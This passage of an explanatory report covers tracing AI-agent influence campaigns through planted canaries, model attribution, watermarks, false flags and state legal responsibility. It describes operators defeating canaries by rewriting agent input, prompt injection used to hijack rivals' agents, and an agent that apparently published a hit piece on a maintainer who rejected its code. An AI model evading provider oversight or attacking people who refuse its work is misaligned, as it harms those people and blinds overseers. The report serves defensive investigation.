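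The server name in Hugging Face's records pointed to OpenAI, which suggests that the split in the evidence wasn't complete, but the two companies had to talk to establish what the name meant. Much of the other evidence pointed to innocent people. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, kept files in a stranger's account, and launched part of the attack from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

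### Planting a signal for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose that investigators make this connection deliberately by planting a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent passes what it reads to the model, so the canary ends up in the provider's logs next to the customer's account.

Suppose the platform in the port case suspects that AI agents run the 300 dockworker accounts. It would need to be an authorized party, an organization whose requests providers have agreed to handle, such as a platform's abuse team or a police force. The platform secretly picks a few signals at random from a list it has drawn up. It writes them into a reply to one of the accounts and records when the agent reads it, say at 2:02 p.m.

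The platform then sends the chosen signals to each participating provider and asks it to search the few minutes around 2:02. The provider counts how many of the signals appear in its model's input during each session, and ranks the sessions that reach an agreed minimum. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the platform the result for further investigation or legal process. Because the provider runs the search internally, the platform can't read unrelated customers' conversations.

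Some agents don't accept messages, so the investigator has to guess where they will go next and plant canaries there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and a search for it finds nothing. This is a serious limitation for influence operations. A platform has many chances to show a canary to an agent that joins groups and answers comments, but a script that only collects news about the port and publishes posts would never read the platform's reply.

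A lexical canary is an exact string of characters, such as an invented case number that appears nowhere else. The provider can find it with an ordinary text search. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as its topic, tone or organization, and the provider needs a trained classifier to recognize it. Semantic canaries are more likely to survive rewording, which removes a case number but usually preserves an angry tone.

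But many unrelated messages are also angry, so a semantic canary identifies a session only in combination with others. To choose canaries, Chocron and colleagues estimated how often each candidate occurred in 500 ordinary items. They dropped the very common ones, which would do little to distinguish one session from another, and the very rare ones, which an operator might notice.

### How many innocent sessions would match

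Suppose that 100,000 sessions were active at a provider during the search window, and that each signal has a 5% chance of appearing in an unrelated session. (Both numbers are invented.) One signal alone would match about 5,000 innocent sessions. If the signals are independent, so that finding one makes the others no more likely, their chances multiply:

- With four signals, 100,000 × 0.05⁴ gives about 0.6 expected false matches.
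- With six signals, 100,000 × 0.05⁶ gives about 0.002.

Whether 0.6 is low enough depends partly on whether the logs contain the right session. If the port firm's agents use this provider, the search will probably return their session and perhaps one other. If they use a private model, the provider's logs won't contain their session, but the four-signal search still has about a 46% chance of returning at least one innocent customer. With six signals, that chance falls below 0.2%. The platform also has to ask several providers, and the false matches add up across them.

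Requiring all six signals will exclude some sessions that contain them, because the classifier will miss some signals. If it recognizes each planted signal 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all six in only 53% of these sessions. Accepting any four of the six raises the share of sessions identified to 98%, but also raises the expected number of false matches from 0.002 to about nine.

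The calculation underestimates the number of innocent matches if signals tend to occur together. Angry messages, for example, are more likely than others to mention a refund. If 5% of sessions contain an angry message and half of those mention a refund, the pair will match 2,500 innocent sessions, while multiplying 5% by 5% predicts only 250. If six signals always occurred together, they would rule out no more sessions than one signal does, and all 5,000 sessions would match.

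Political campaigns make this problem worse. In the week of the port vote, journalists, students and genuine campaigners would all ask chatbots about the lease, and their sessions would share topics with the platform's reply. A signal based on an unusual way of telling a story would probably be more useful than one based on mentions of jobs at the port.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they used 200,000 synthetic exchanges and 30 writing habits they could plant in the human's messages. For web browsing, they planted signals in pages from a sample of 10,000 and measured false matches on about 200,000 unaltered pages. For hacking, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, attempted 15 practice break-ins. None of these settings was an influence campaign, although the conversations were the most similar to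 one.

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to avoid them. A text search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and, in the hacking test, every random identifier planted in a server's responses. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the canary to the model, because an agent's software often strips or summarizes a page first. The eight most durable visible canaries each survived more than 60% of the time even when another AI model had extracted the page's content.

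Semantic canaries produced more false matches. In the table, the last column applies each measured rate to the 100,000 sessions in the invented example.

| Setting | Signals planted | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched | False matches among 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
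| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Hacking | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Hacking | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

Even the most selective settings would wrongly flag around 200 sessions from a provider of that size and miss more than a fifth of the ones they should catch. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, and it could be very useful for that, since 200 sessions are much easier to examine than 100,000. But the list wouldn't justify suspending everyone on it. A platform could repeat the test another day with new signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times, though a customer whose ordinary work resembled the planted content might well match twice.

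The hacking results also suggest that real signals can be far from independent. At one setting, an unmarked session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 signal detectors (22.5%). If the detectors were independent, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would match at least five of seven chosen signals. The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high. That rate comes from only 150 sessions, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the detectors don't appear to be independent.

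The detection rates may be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find a signal in. Chocron and colleagues didn't compare samples of matched length.

Searching for lexical canaries takes little compute. Chocron and colleagues timed the search on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. The time fell by about half when they compared tokens (the word fragments in which providers already store text) instead of characters. Semantic canaries take more compute because a classifier has to score every session in the window, but providers already run similar small classifiers to enforce their safety rules. For both kinds, the compute needed depends on the number of sessions active in the window, not the size of the whole archive. A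 window with 100,000 sessions would be much larger than any collection Chocron and colleagues timed.

An operator who expects such a search can alter what the agent reads before it reaches the provider. This easily defeats lexical canaries. Semantic canaries mostly survive general rewording, but if the operator knows the list of possible signals, they become much less reliable, particularly in conversations. The remaining protection is that altering or discarding the agent's input makes the agent worse at its job. This would matter to a fraudster whose agent has to respond to each victim. It may matter less to a propagandist, whose agents can ignore most replies and keep posting.

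The protocol also assumes that the provider is honest. A provider controlled by the state that ordered the campaign could report that it had found nothing.

### Recognizing the model

An investigator who knew which company's model an agent used could send the request to that company alone. The agent's writing is one possible clue. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 60% of the texts and the exact model for 11%.

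It was almost never wrong about texts from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but it named the right company for only 35% of texts from the other eight. It named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

Some of these errors would send an investigator to the wrong company. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's models. A likely reason is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output and its model picks up some of the other's style. If an operator were running Kimi K3 privately, a platform relying on the detector would send its canary request to Anthropic, and any match in Anthropic's logs would point to an innocent customer.

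Accuracy is higher when the investigator already has a short list of candidate models. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier to choose among eight models from different families, and it was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They then had a model paraphrase the texts in full, and removed formatting, capitals, punctuation and the opening and closing words. The classifier was still right 56% of the time. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Given two Llama models, the classifier picked the right one 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

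Classifiers also have trouble with new models and new kinds of text, because they learn from examples of particular ones. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports 74% accuracy when both the model and the kind of text are unfamiliar, using a method that estimates how likely each model family is to produce the text. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, since each study used its own models and texts. Real posts may also be harder to attribute than the texts in any of these tests. About 95% of the responses that Modarres and colleagues used had more than 50 words, while an account posing as a dockworker may post only ten.

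An agent that operates a web browser leaves other traces in how it clicks, scrolls and pauses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models carrying out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, using tracking code that any website could add to its own pages. Their classifier, which identifies the model from these traces, had an F1 score of 96% for the easiest model to recognize and 45% for the hardest. F1 falls both when the classifier misses a model and when it mistakes another model for that one.

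All the agents in that test used the same software to control the browser. When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched to different software, a classifier trained on the original setup did little better than chance. Training it on both setups brought the average score to between 74% and 81%. The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were absent from its training data. The model it identified most easily after training on examples of it was among the hardest to flag as unfamiliar when those examples were left out.

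This sensitivity to software could help a platform. If all 300 dockworker accounts click with the same unusual rhythm, they may well run on the same setup, whichever model they use.

Desai and colleagues also asked models to identify human writers. Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. The method needs a writer whose work the model has probably seen in training, and it does poorly on AI-generated text. So it is more likely to expose a prolific dissident who writes her own posts than an operator who leaves the writing to agents.

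Identifying the model is not enough to identify the user. If the text came from Claude, the investigator knows to ask Anthropic, but Anthropic still has to find the right customer. If it came from a model that anyone can download, there may be no company to ask.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text as its model generates it. In the most common design, as Chocron and colleagues describe it, the software divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step and steers the model toward green words. A detector then checks whether the text contains more green words than chance would produce.

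Watermarks are difficult to detect in short posts. Suppose half the words in ordinary text would be green by chance. In a 200-word article, 130 green words would be very strong evidence of a watermark, since fewer than one in 10,000 unwatermarked articles would have that many. A 20-word comment with the same proportion would have 13 green words, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. A platform that had already linked the 300 dockworkers could solve this problem by testing all their comments together.

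Paraphrasing the text with a second model destroys a word-level watermark. Newer designs put the pattern into the meaning of sentences, which makes it harder to remove. But Chocron and colleagues point out that at best a watermark proves which model wrote the text, not which account requested it. A provider could in principle give every customer a different pattern, but telling hundreds of thousands of patterns apart would require much more text than detecting one. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately can also leave the watermark out.

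Images and videos can carry a provenance record, which is signed information attached to the file about the software that made or edited it. C2PA is the best-known standard for these records. The signature makes a record hard to alter without detection, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and platforms may discard it during upload. Investigators therefore learn very little from a missing record.

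A surviving record usually identifies the tool but not the person who used it. Investigators could still learn from it whom to ask. For example, an intact record in one of the Bangladeshi fake-news operator's images could have identified the company whose model made the image.

### Agent identifiers and identity checks

Agents could also carry identifiers from the start. An agent identifier is a credential that an agent would show to the websites it visits, and a registry or a provider's records would link that credential to the agent's operator. Identifiers would be most useful for accidents. If a badly configured agent flooded a shop's website with requests, the shop could find the operator and have the agent stopped.

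They would do less against covert campaigns. Clark and Landau's objection to putting license plates on data packets applies here too, since a determined offender will work through somebody else's machine. Influence agents can avoid identification even more simply, because they pose as people and their operators have no reason to disclose that they are agents. To catch them this way, a platform would have to check every user's identity, which would greatly reduce the privacy of real dockworkers who don't want their employer to know their views. Chocron and colleagues consider it an advantage of their protocol that ordinary operators don't have to register or keep revealing who they are.

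A canary search traces an agent only as far as an account, which may be linked to nothing more than a throwaway email address. Providers can reduce this problem by asking customers for identification, such as a passport, a company registration or a payment card in their name. These checks make it harder to open an anonymous account, but a thief can still use an account whose owner passed them. Stolen logins can be easy to get. OpenAI reported that one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a single public dataset.

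A reseller that buys access in bulk may appear to the provider as one large customer, so the investigator has to take the request to the reseller, which may keep poor records or none. In the port case, even a perfect identity check would identify only the marketing firm, which could pass the check without lying.

This kind of search can sometimes still reach an operator who uses an open-weight model. Many people use these models through hosting services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which have customer accounts, and Chocron and colleagues include these services among the providers that could answer a request. If the operator runs the model privately, there is no provider log to search. A cloud company that rents out the machines may know who pays for them, but it would not normally have a record of what the agents read or wrote.

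## False flags, contractors and plausible deniability

The operators described so far mostly tried to hide their traces. An operator can also plant traces that point to somebody else, and a sponsor can work through enough intermediaries that investigators never trace the posts back to it. The best-documented false flags come from hacking, where investigators can examine a program's code for signs of forgery.

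### A forged clue at the 2018 Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and wiped files in nearby hotels. Some analysts noticed similarities to code used by Chinese hacking groups, and others to code used by North Korea's Lazarus Group. These similarities were poor evidence of who was responsible because, as the security research team Cisco Talos pointed out, two groups may have taken code from the same public source, or one may have copied the other's features to mislead analysts.

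The security firm Kaspersky reported a more specific match on its research blog, Securelist. Microsoft's programming software adds a hidden record of the tools used, called a Rich header, to the programs it builds. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a known Lazarus program.

But the header didn't match the program it was in. It listed parts of Microsoft's old Visual Studio 6, while the program contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware. Kaspersky also found a second copy of the wiper with a genuine header. According to its timestamp, the attackers built this copy shortly after the attack on the hotels. They had also removed a 60-minute delay, so they were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the forged header.

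This discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus without identifying anyone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers used a VPN service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, but anyone can become a customer of either. According to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the UK government blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

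Kaspersky could expose the forgery because a program's header has to match the rest of the program. A social media post offers fewer checks of this kind. If an operator adds typical Russian grammar mistakes to an English post, nothing else in the post has to match them.

### How Turla used Iranian hackers' tools

Turla, a hacking group that many analysts link to Russia, left evidence that was genuine but misleading. In late 2017 and early 2018, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned twice that Turla was using tools called Neuron and Nautilus. Later analysis found that the tools were very likely Iranian. In a joint advisory (NSA, 2019), the NCSC and the US National Security Agency explain how they distinguished Turla from the Iranian group.

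A tool had been installed on some victims' computers from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers had later connected to it. That alone could have meant the two groups were working together, but Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 network addresses for one of the Iranians' backdoors. A log that investigators recovered had entries such as "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!" next to possible finds. A partner would have had a list of the backdoors' locations and wouldn't have needed to scan for them. The agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know what Turla was doing.

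Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's own systems and copied files, passwords and a record of what its members typed. This explains how Turla could operate tools that required the Iranians' secret keys.

The NCSC said the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims. A victim that examined only its own server would have found no forged header, just real Iranian tools and, in some cases, instructions from a real Iranian control server. The agencies could correct the mistake because they could compare many victims and see Turla's activity elsewhere. The advisory describes Turla as gathering intelligence for its own purposes, so the misdirection may have been a side benefit.

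An influence operator could do something similar by hijacking accounts that another state's operators had built. The accounts' old posts and phone numbers would then point to the wrong state.

### What cheap imitation does to a clue

Copying a Rich header required knowledge that few people have, but anyone can ask a language model to write like someone else. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that models make it substantially easier to hide one's own style or impersonate another writer. In one experiment it describes, GPT-4o's imitations of particular writers were still statistically distinguishable from those writers' own work. But that experiment used creative writing, and an investigator with a few short posts from an unknown propagandist has much less text to compare.

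Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens a clue. It multiplies the prior probability that each suspect is responsible by the chance that this suspect would leave the clue, then divides by the sum of these products for all suspects.

Suppose investigators start with a 60% probability that state A ran a campaign, 10% for state B and 30% for everyone else. They then find that the posts are written in A's usual style. As long as that style is hard to imitate, they might put the chance of seeing it at 80% if A is responsible, 10% if B is, and 20% if someone else is. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.48, 0.01 and 0.06, which add up to 0.55. The updated probability that A ran the campaign is 0.48 / 0.55, or 87%.

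Now suppose that anyone can imitate the style. B and the others become more likely to produce it, and A becomes less likely to, since A can also disguise its own writing. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Suspect | Before the clue | Chance of the clue if hard to imitate | Result | Chance of the clue if easy to imitate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | 80% | 87% | 50% | 65% |
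| State B | 10% | 10% | 2% | 40% | 9% |
| Others | 30% | 20% | 11% | 40% | 26% |

The posts are the same in both cases, but the clue is fairly strong evidence in the first and almost no evidence in the second. If B is known to be trying to frame A, the clue can even count slightly against A. If there is a 90% chance that B would leave the clue, and the other chances are as in the "easy to imitate" column, the probability that A is responsible falls to 59% and the probability that B is responsible rises to 18%.

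Some evidence suggests that hackers' methods are becoming easy to imitate too. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the public profiles of five state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea and had them attack simulated networks. In the ten experiments on an office network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used also appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The agents ran on a capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and needed little more than a description of the group.

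Balassone and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that developed the agents, conclude that attribution based on techniques is collapsing, but their results don't quite establish that. The profiles overlap, so a technique that matches one group may match several. All five agents began with the same scanning and password guessing, and in ten experiments on a better-defended network they rarely got much further. In eight of the ten office experiments, they took over the defenders' own monitoring software, a technique that isn't in any of the profiles. None used custom malware or encrypted control channels, which would take more work to copy. The list of techniques alone might fool an analyst, but examining the malware as well would provide more evidence.

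### Why some clues keep their value

A clue remains useful if an impostor would find it expensive or dangerous to produce. Suppose investigators find a payment to the operator from a bank account that state A's intelligence service controls. A would usually avoid such a mistake, so the chance of finding the payment might be only 30% if A is responsible. But if the chance is 1% if someone else is responsible, the payment is 30 times as likely to be found in A's case, and the same calculation raises the probability that A is responsible from 60% to 98%.

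A clue that is hard to fake can still support the wrong conclusion. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tested traps that required attacking agents to write some text to get resources they wanted. In two of these traps, the method identified the model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Six models were told to give a false name, but their writing still helped to identify them. An operator may therefore have trouble disguising a model, but can easily choose a different one. Israeli, Iranian and Chinese operators have all used Chinese models, so the use of a Chinese model is very weak evidence of a Chinese sponsor.

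Several weak clues can together make a strong case if they are independent. If investigators find three clues as strong as the original stylistic one, such as A's typical grammar mistakes, office hours and favorite slogans, Bayes' rule raises the probability that A is responsible to over 99%. But somebody could produce all three by telling an agent to behave like one of A's propagandists. The clues would then have a single source and should count only once. Because that source is easy to fake, the probability would be closer to 65%.

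*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tests a method for linking separate attacks by AI agents and advises that style be "decomposed rather than trusted wholesale". Style improved the results in its tests, but some of the signal came from how the attacks were structured. An investigator who separates the two can see how much of a match would remain if someone had faked the style.

### Contractors and people who don't know the client

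Sponsors can also avoid attribution without forging anything. In the port case, investigators who find the marketing firm have found the real operator, but the businessman behind the shell company can say he has never heard of the firm.

Influence-for-hire makes this denial easier to believe because the firm has other customers. When one network carries several clients' posts, as LKM Company's may have done, the content may not reveal who is paying for what. A firm can also claim that it was promoting itself or testing a product. Even if investigators prove that a ministry was a customer, it may have bought ordinary advertising, and they still need the contract or messages that describe the covert work. (A state's legal responsibility for a contractor depends on a separate test.)

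Workers who don't know who the client is add another layer of concealment. If a journalist asks, they can sincerely deny any connection to the sponsor, as the local researchers in "Dark Clark" could have done. They also give the operation real names, faces and work histories, which pass checks that an invented person would fail. But they may keep messages, pay slips and the phone number of whoever recruited them. Each layer hides the sponsor from outsiders but also creates witnesses, who may not yet understand what they saw.

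AI agents let a sponsor run an influence operation with fewer people who could expose it. Suppose each person involved has an independent 2% chance of exposing the operation in a given year by leaking documents, defecting or talking after an arrest. With 50 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 64%. With three people and a set of agents, it is about 6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because each of the three would know far more than a typical troll farm employee and could describe the whole operation to investigators.

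Agents can also leak information about their operators. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) examined 370,737 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. A search for text patterns flagged 26.8% of the posts as disclosing private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. Such searches can produce many false alarms, so the real share may be much lower, but an investigator may need only one genuine disclosure to identify the operator.

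### The excuse that the system acted on its own

An operator caught running AI agents can say that the agents did something nobody ordered. Esteban Ponce de León of the Digital Forensic Research Lab calls this a "deniability shield", according to RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026). A person programs an agent, the agent posts something, and readers assume the agent came up with it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that public evidence alone can't show whether an operator ordered a particular post. Whatever an agent might write by itself, an operator could have privately instructed it to write the same words at the same time. They allow that an agent may react to a surprising event too fast for a person to have ordered the reaction, but a slow reaction isn't evidence either way.

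Simulated agents at the University of Southern California coordinated on their own, so some people go too far when they reject the excuse of autonomy by denying that agents act independently at all. Schneier's *On Moltbook* quotes a developer of agent systems who said that on the network "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But a person still had to set the goal and assemble the agents in the California study, as The Washington Times (2026) noted in its report.

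A better test is who set the goal, who paid for the system and who kept it running after the harm was known. For example, in early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the project, rejected the change, a long personal attack on him appeared on the agent's blog. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints his account of what happened next.

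The agent's operator came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering or reading the attack. The operator said most instructions were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". The operator had switched between several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did.

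Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent. The agent worked almost without pause for 59 hours and wrote long posts faster than a person could, which supports the first explanation. But the operator's statement cannot be verified, and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity.

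The test establishes responsibility more clearly than authorship. The operator chose the agent's task, provided its computer and accounts, told it to respond without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. If the denial is true, the operator didn't order the attack but is still responsible for running an agent with almost no supervision and for failing to stop it.

In the port case, the businessman could blame the marketing firm, and the firm could blame its agents. An email ordering a smear would defeat both excuses. Without such an email, investigators could check whether the businessman paid the firm's next invoice, as well as examining the agents' instructions and logs. Paying after newspapers had reported the smear would be good evidence that he accepted it, but not that he had requested it.

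An operator's denial is more plausible if an outsider hijacked the agent. A prompt injection is text that tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that found 506 such attacks in Moltbook's first 72 hours. Some could make an agent follow accounts or upvote posts, and others could take effect long after the agent had read them. Somebody could use prompt injection to run a false flag operation by making a rival's agents spread propaganda. The operation would use the rival's real equipment, as Turla did. An operator who claims to be a victim should be able to produce the text that the agent read.

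### When being suspected is useful

A denial can be useful to a government even when it is unconvincing. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) challenge the usual view that a covert operation succeeds only if its sponsor can plausibly deny it. They distinguish between whether people can see who is responsible and whether the sponsor admits it. Many covert operations had an obvious sponsor that did not acknowledge them, a situation they call implausible deniability.

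British officials made a similar distinction in 1964. In an "untraceable" operation, the government's role "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". In a "deniable" one, there might be good evidence of British involvement, but ministers thought they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war in Yemen in the 1960s was deniable in this sense. Egypt, whose interests it targeted, knew about it, and President Nasser even sent the people running it a Christmas card.

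Cormac and Aldrich describe several ways a state can gain from an open secret. It can warn an opponent without forcing that opponent to retaliate, since both sides can pretend nothing happened. It can also delay a response while allies argue about the evidence. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghanistan, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on the Soviet Union to negotiate.

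A reputation for secret power can be valuable too. According to Cormac and Aldrich, the Kremlin benefits when Western commentators see Russian subversion everywhere. The Soviet Union considered some of its forgeries successful even after the Americans exposed them, because they reminded foreign leaders of things the Americans had actually done. A public attribution can therefore add to an operation's effect, especially if it exaggerates what the operation achieved.

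Most of their examples are wars and raids, which are harder to hide than fake accounts. They also acknowledge that undiscovered operations can't appear in their evidence, so the record favors their argument. Open secrecy also has drawbacks. British raids in Indonesia failed to send the intended warning because the Indonesian army communicated so poorly, and rumors of secret plots can increase tension in ways the sponsor can't control.

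Suspicion can help or hurt an influence operation, depending on the operation's purpose. The port campaign works only if voters believe they are hearing from dockworkers, so even an unproved rumor linking it to the minister's government could ruin it. An operation meant to frighten people or make them distrust an election can survive exposure, and may benefit from it. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, similarly argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences a state depends on for its power.

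A state that mainly wants to avoid admitting anything may only need to claim that the AI agents acted on their own. Officials can repeat this excuse even if few people believe it, and allies who want to avoid a confrontation can pretend to accept it.

### Mistaking spam for a foreign state

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame a state that wasn't involved. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) describes an Australian case. On August 19, 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted very similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, a former defense minister who was suing a former employee for defamation. The accounts looked fake, and many claimed to be in the United States. Hardly anyone saw the original posts, but screenshots reached hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom suspected that Reynolds had paid for the posts.

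A day later the story was national news. Some outlets wrote that a foreign state was probably responsible, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that foreign state actors might be targeting her. She had to publicly deny knowing anything about the accounts.

Thomas looked at what else the accounts had posted. The same account might pose as a woman in Los Angeles interested in city services and then as a Canadian worried about a party leader. The accounts posted for and against both sides of politics in three countries, apparently using AI to comment on whatever was in the news. Many followed cryptocurrency and marketing accounts. Thomas thinks the owners may have been preparing their accounts for sale as fake followers and using the political posts to make them look real. She doesn't prove this, but it explains the accounts' behavior much better than a campaign for or against Reynolds.

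The accounts were coordinated and probably not Australian, but neither fact showed that a foreign state ran them. The journalists had looked only at one day's posts on one topic. A sample of the accounts' other posts would have made the political explanation much less likely.

The earlier example also did not account for how rare state operations are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 fake networks belongs to a state and the rest are commercial, and that coordinated political posts written by AI appear in 90% of state networks and 20% of commercial ones. A network with such posts then has only about a 4% chance of belonging to a state. The example's starting probability of 60% for state A would be reasonable only if investigators already had other evidence against that state.

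Thomas would take a state link more seriously if accounts coordinated to share a government's propaganda, or if a large, sustained campaign had a clear political aim and no commercial motive. But AI agents have made size a weaker clue, and a private activist may also have a consistent political aim.

Real people can also look coordinated. If the dockworkers' union in the port case asked its members to post the same message at noon, a platform would see hundreds of nearly identical posts within minutes. If the platform called the members foreign bots, it would silence voters with a direct interest in the lease and give the government a reason to ignore them.

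## When a state is legally responsible

Suppose investigators in the port case get past the marketing firm and the businessman, and prove that the trade minister's own ministry paid for the fake dockworkers. That identifies the sponsor, but it doesn't yet show that the minister's state broke international law. The usual test comes from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Public argument about influence operations is mostly about who did it, but proving a breach may be the bigger obstacle.

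Courts and governments treat most of the articles as statements of customary law, even though the articles aren't a treaty. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state. An organ can be any part of the government, central or local, and officials of any rank count. OpenAI linked the campaign against Sanae Takaichi to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Proof that a provincial police officer ran it on duty would satisfy Article 4, even if nobody in Beijing knew. But "associated with" does not establish this, because the phrase could also describe a contractor.

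Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the state's own law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A private railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest somebody, but not when it sells a ticket. Maddocks, a legal scholar, explains that the rule should prevent states from escaping responsibility by outsourcing work their own organs once did. Article 5 will rarely cover influence-for-hire, because few states have a law empowering a marketing firm to create fake dockworker personas.

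Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of an organ or empowered body acting in its official capacity, even if that organ or body exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. For example, two Mexican army officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. Spain's government had argued in 1898 that without such a rule, states would have an easy excuse, since outsiders can rarely prove whether an official was following orders.

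Article 8 attributes the conduct of private people and firms to a state if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carried it out. Any one of these three is enough, but it has to relate to the conduct in dispute, not just to their general relationship with the state.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct after the fact by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed and decided to prolong the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. A minister who only welcomes the dockworkers' posts has not adopted them as the state's own conduct.

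A state isn't automatically responsible for the acts of a company it owns, even one it founded, because the company is legally separate. It can be responsible if the company exercises public powers or if the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. ANO Dialog was founded by the Moscow city government, which is an organ of Russia, but that alone wouldn't make Russia responsible for ANO Dialog's misleading polls in Moldova. An accuser would need evidence that officials ordered the polls or that ANO Dialog functioned in practice as part of the government.

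### How much control is enough

In the leading case on control, Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, a rebel group. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled in 1986 that the contras' acts were not those of the United States, even though it had helped finance, organize, train and equip them, select their targets and plan their operation as a whole. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the alleged violations.

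The court also examined something close to an influence operation, a manual called *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare* that the CIA had supplied to the contras in 1983. Along with advice on winning people over, it suggested "neutralizing" judges and officials in front of a crowd for propaganda effect, and leading demonstrators into a clash with the authorities so that somebody would die and become a martyr. According to press reports, a low-level contract employee wrote it, and a congressional committee found that almost nobody else at the CIA had paid it much attention.

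Poor supervision did not excuse the United States. The court treated the supply of the manual as American conduct and held that the United States had encouraged unlawful acts, but it did not attribute the contras' own violence to the United States. A state can therefore be responsible for what it supplied without being responsible for everything the recipients did with it.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the effective control test as too strict. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, it required only "overall control" of an organized armed group. Financing and equipping the group is not enough. The state must also help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it need not have controlled a particular attack. The chamber still required specific instructions from the state for acts by private individuals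 and loosely organized groups.

The International Court of Justice returned to the question in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), Bosnia's case against Serbia. It declined to use the overall control test to decide state responsibility, because the test stretched the connection between a state and private conduct too far. It kept the effective control test and required such control over each operation in which violations occurred. Under a separate test of "complete dependence", the court treats a group like a state organ if the group depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument.

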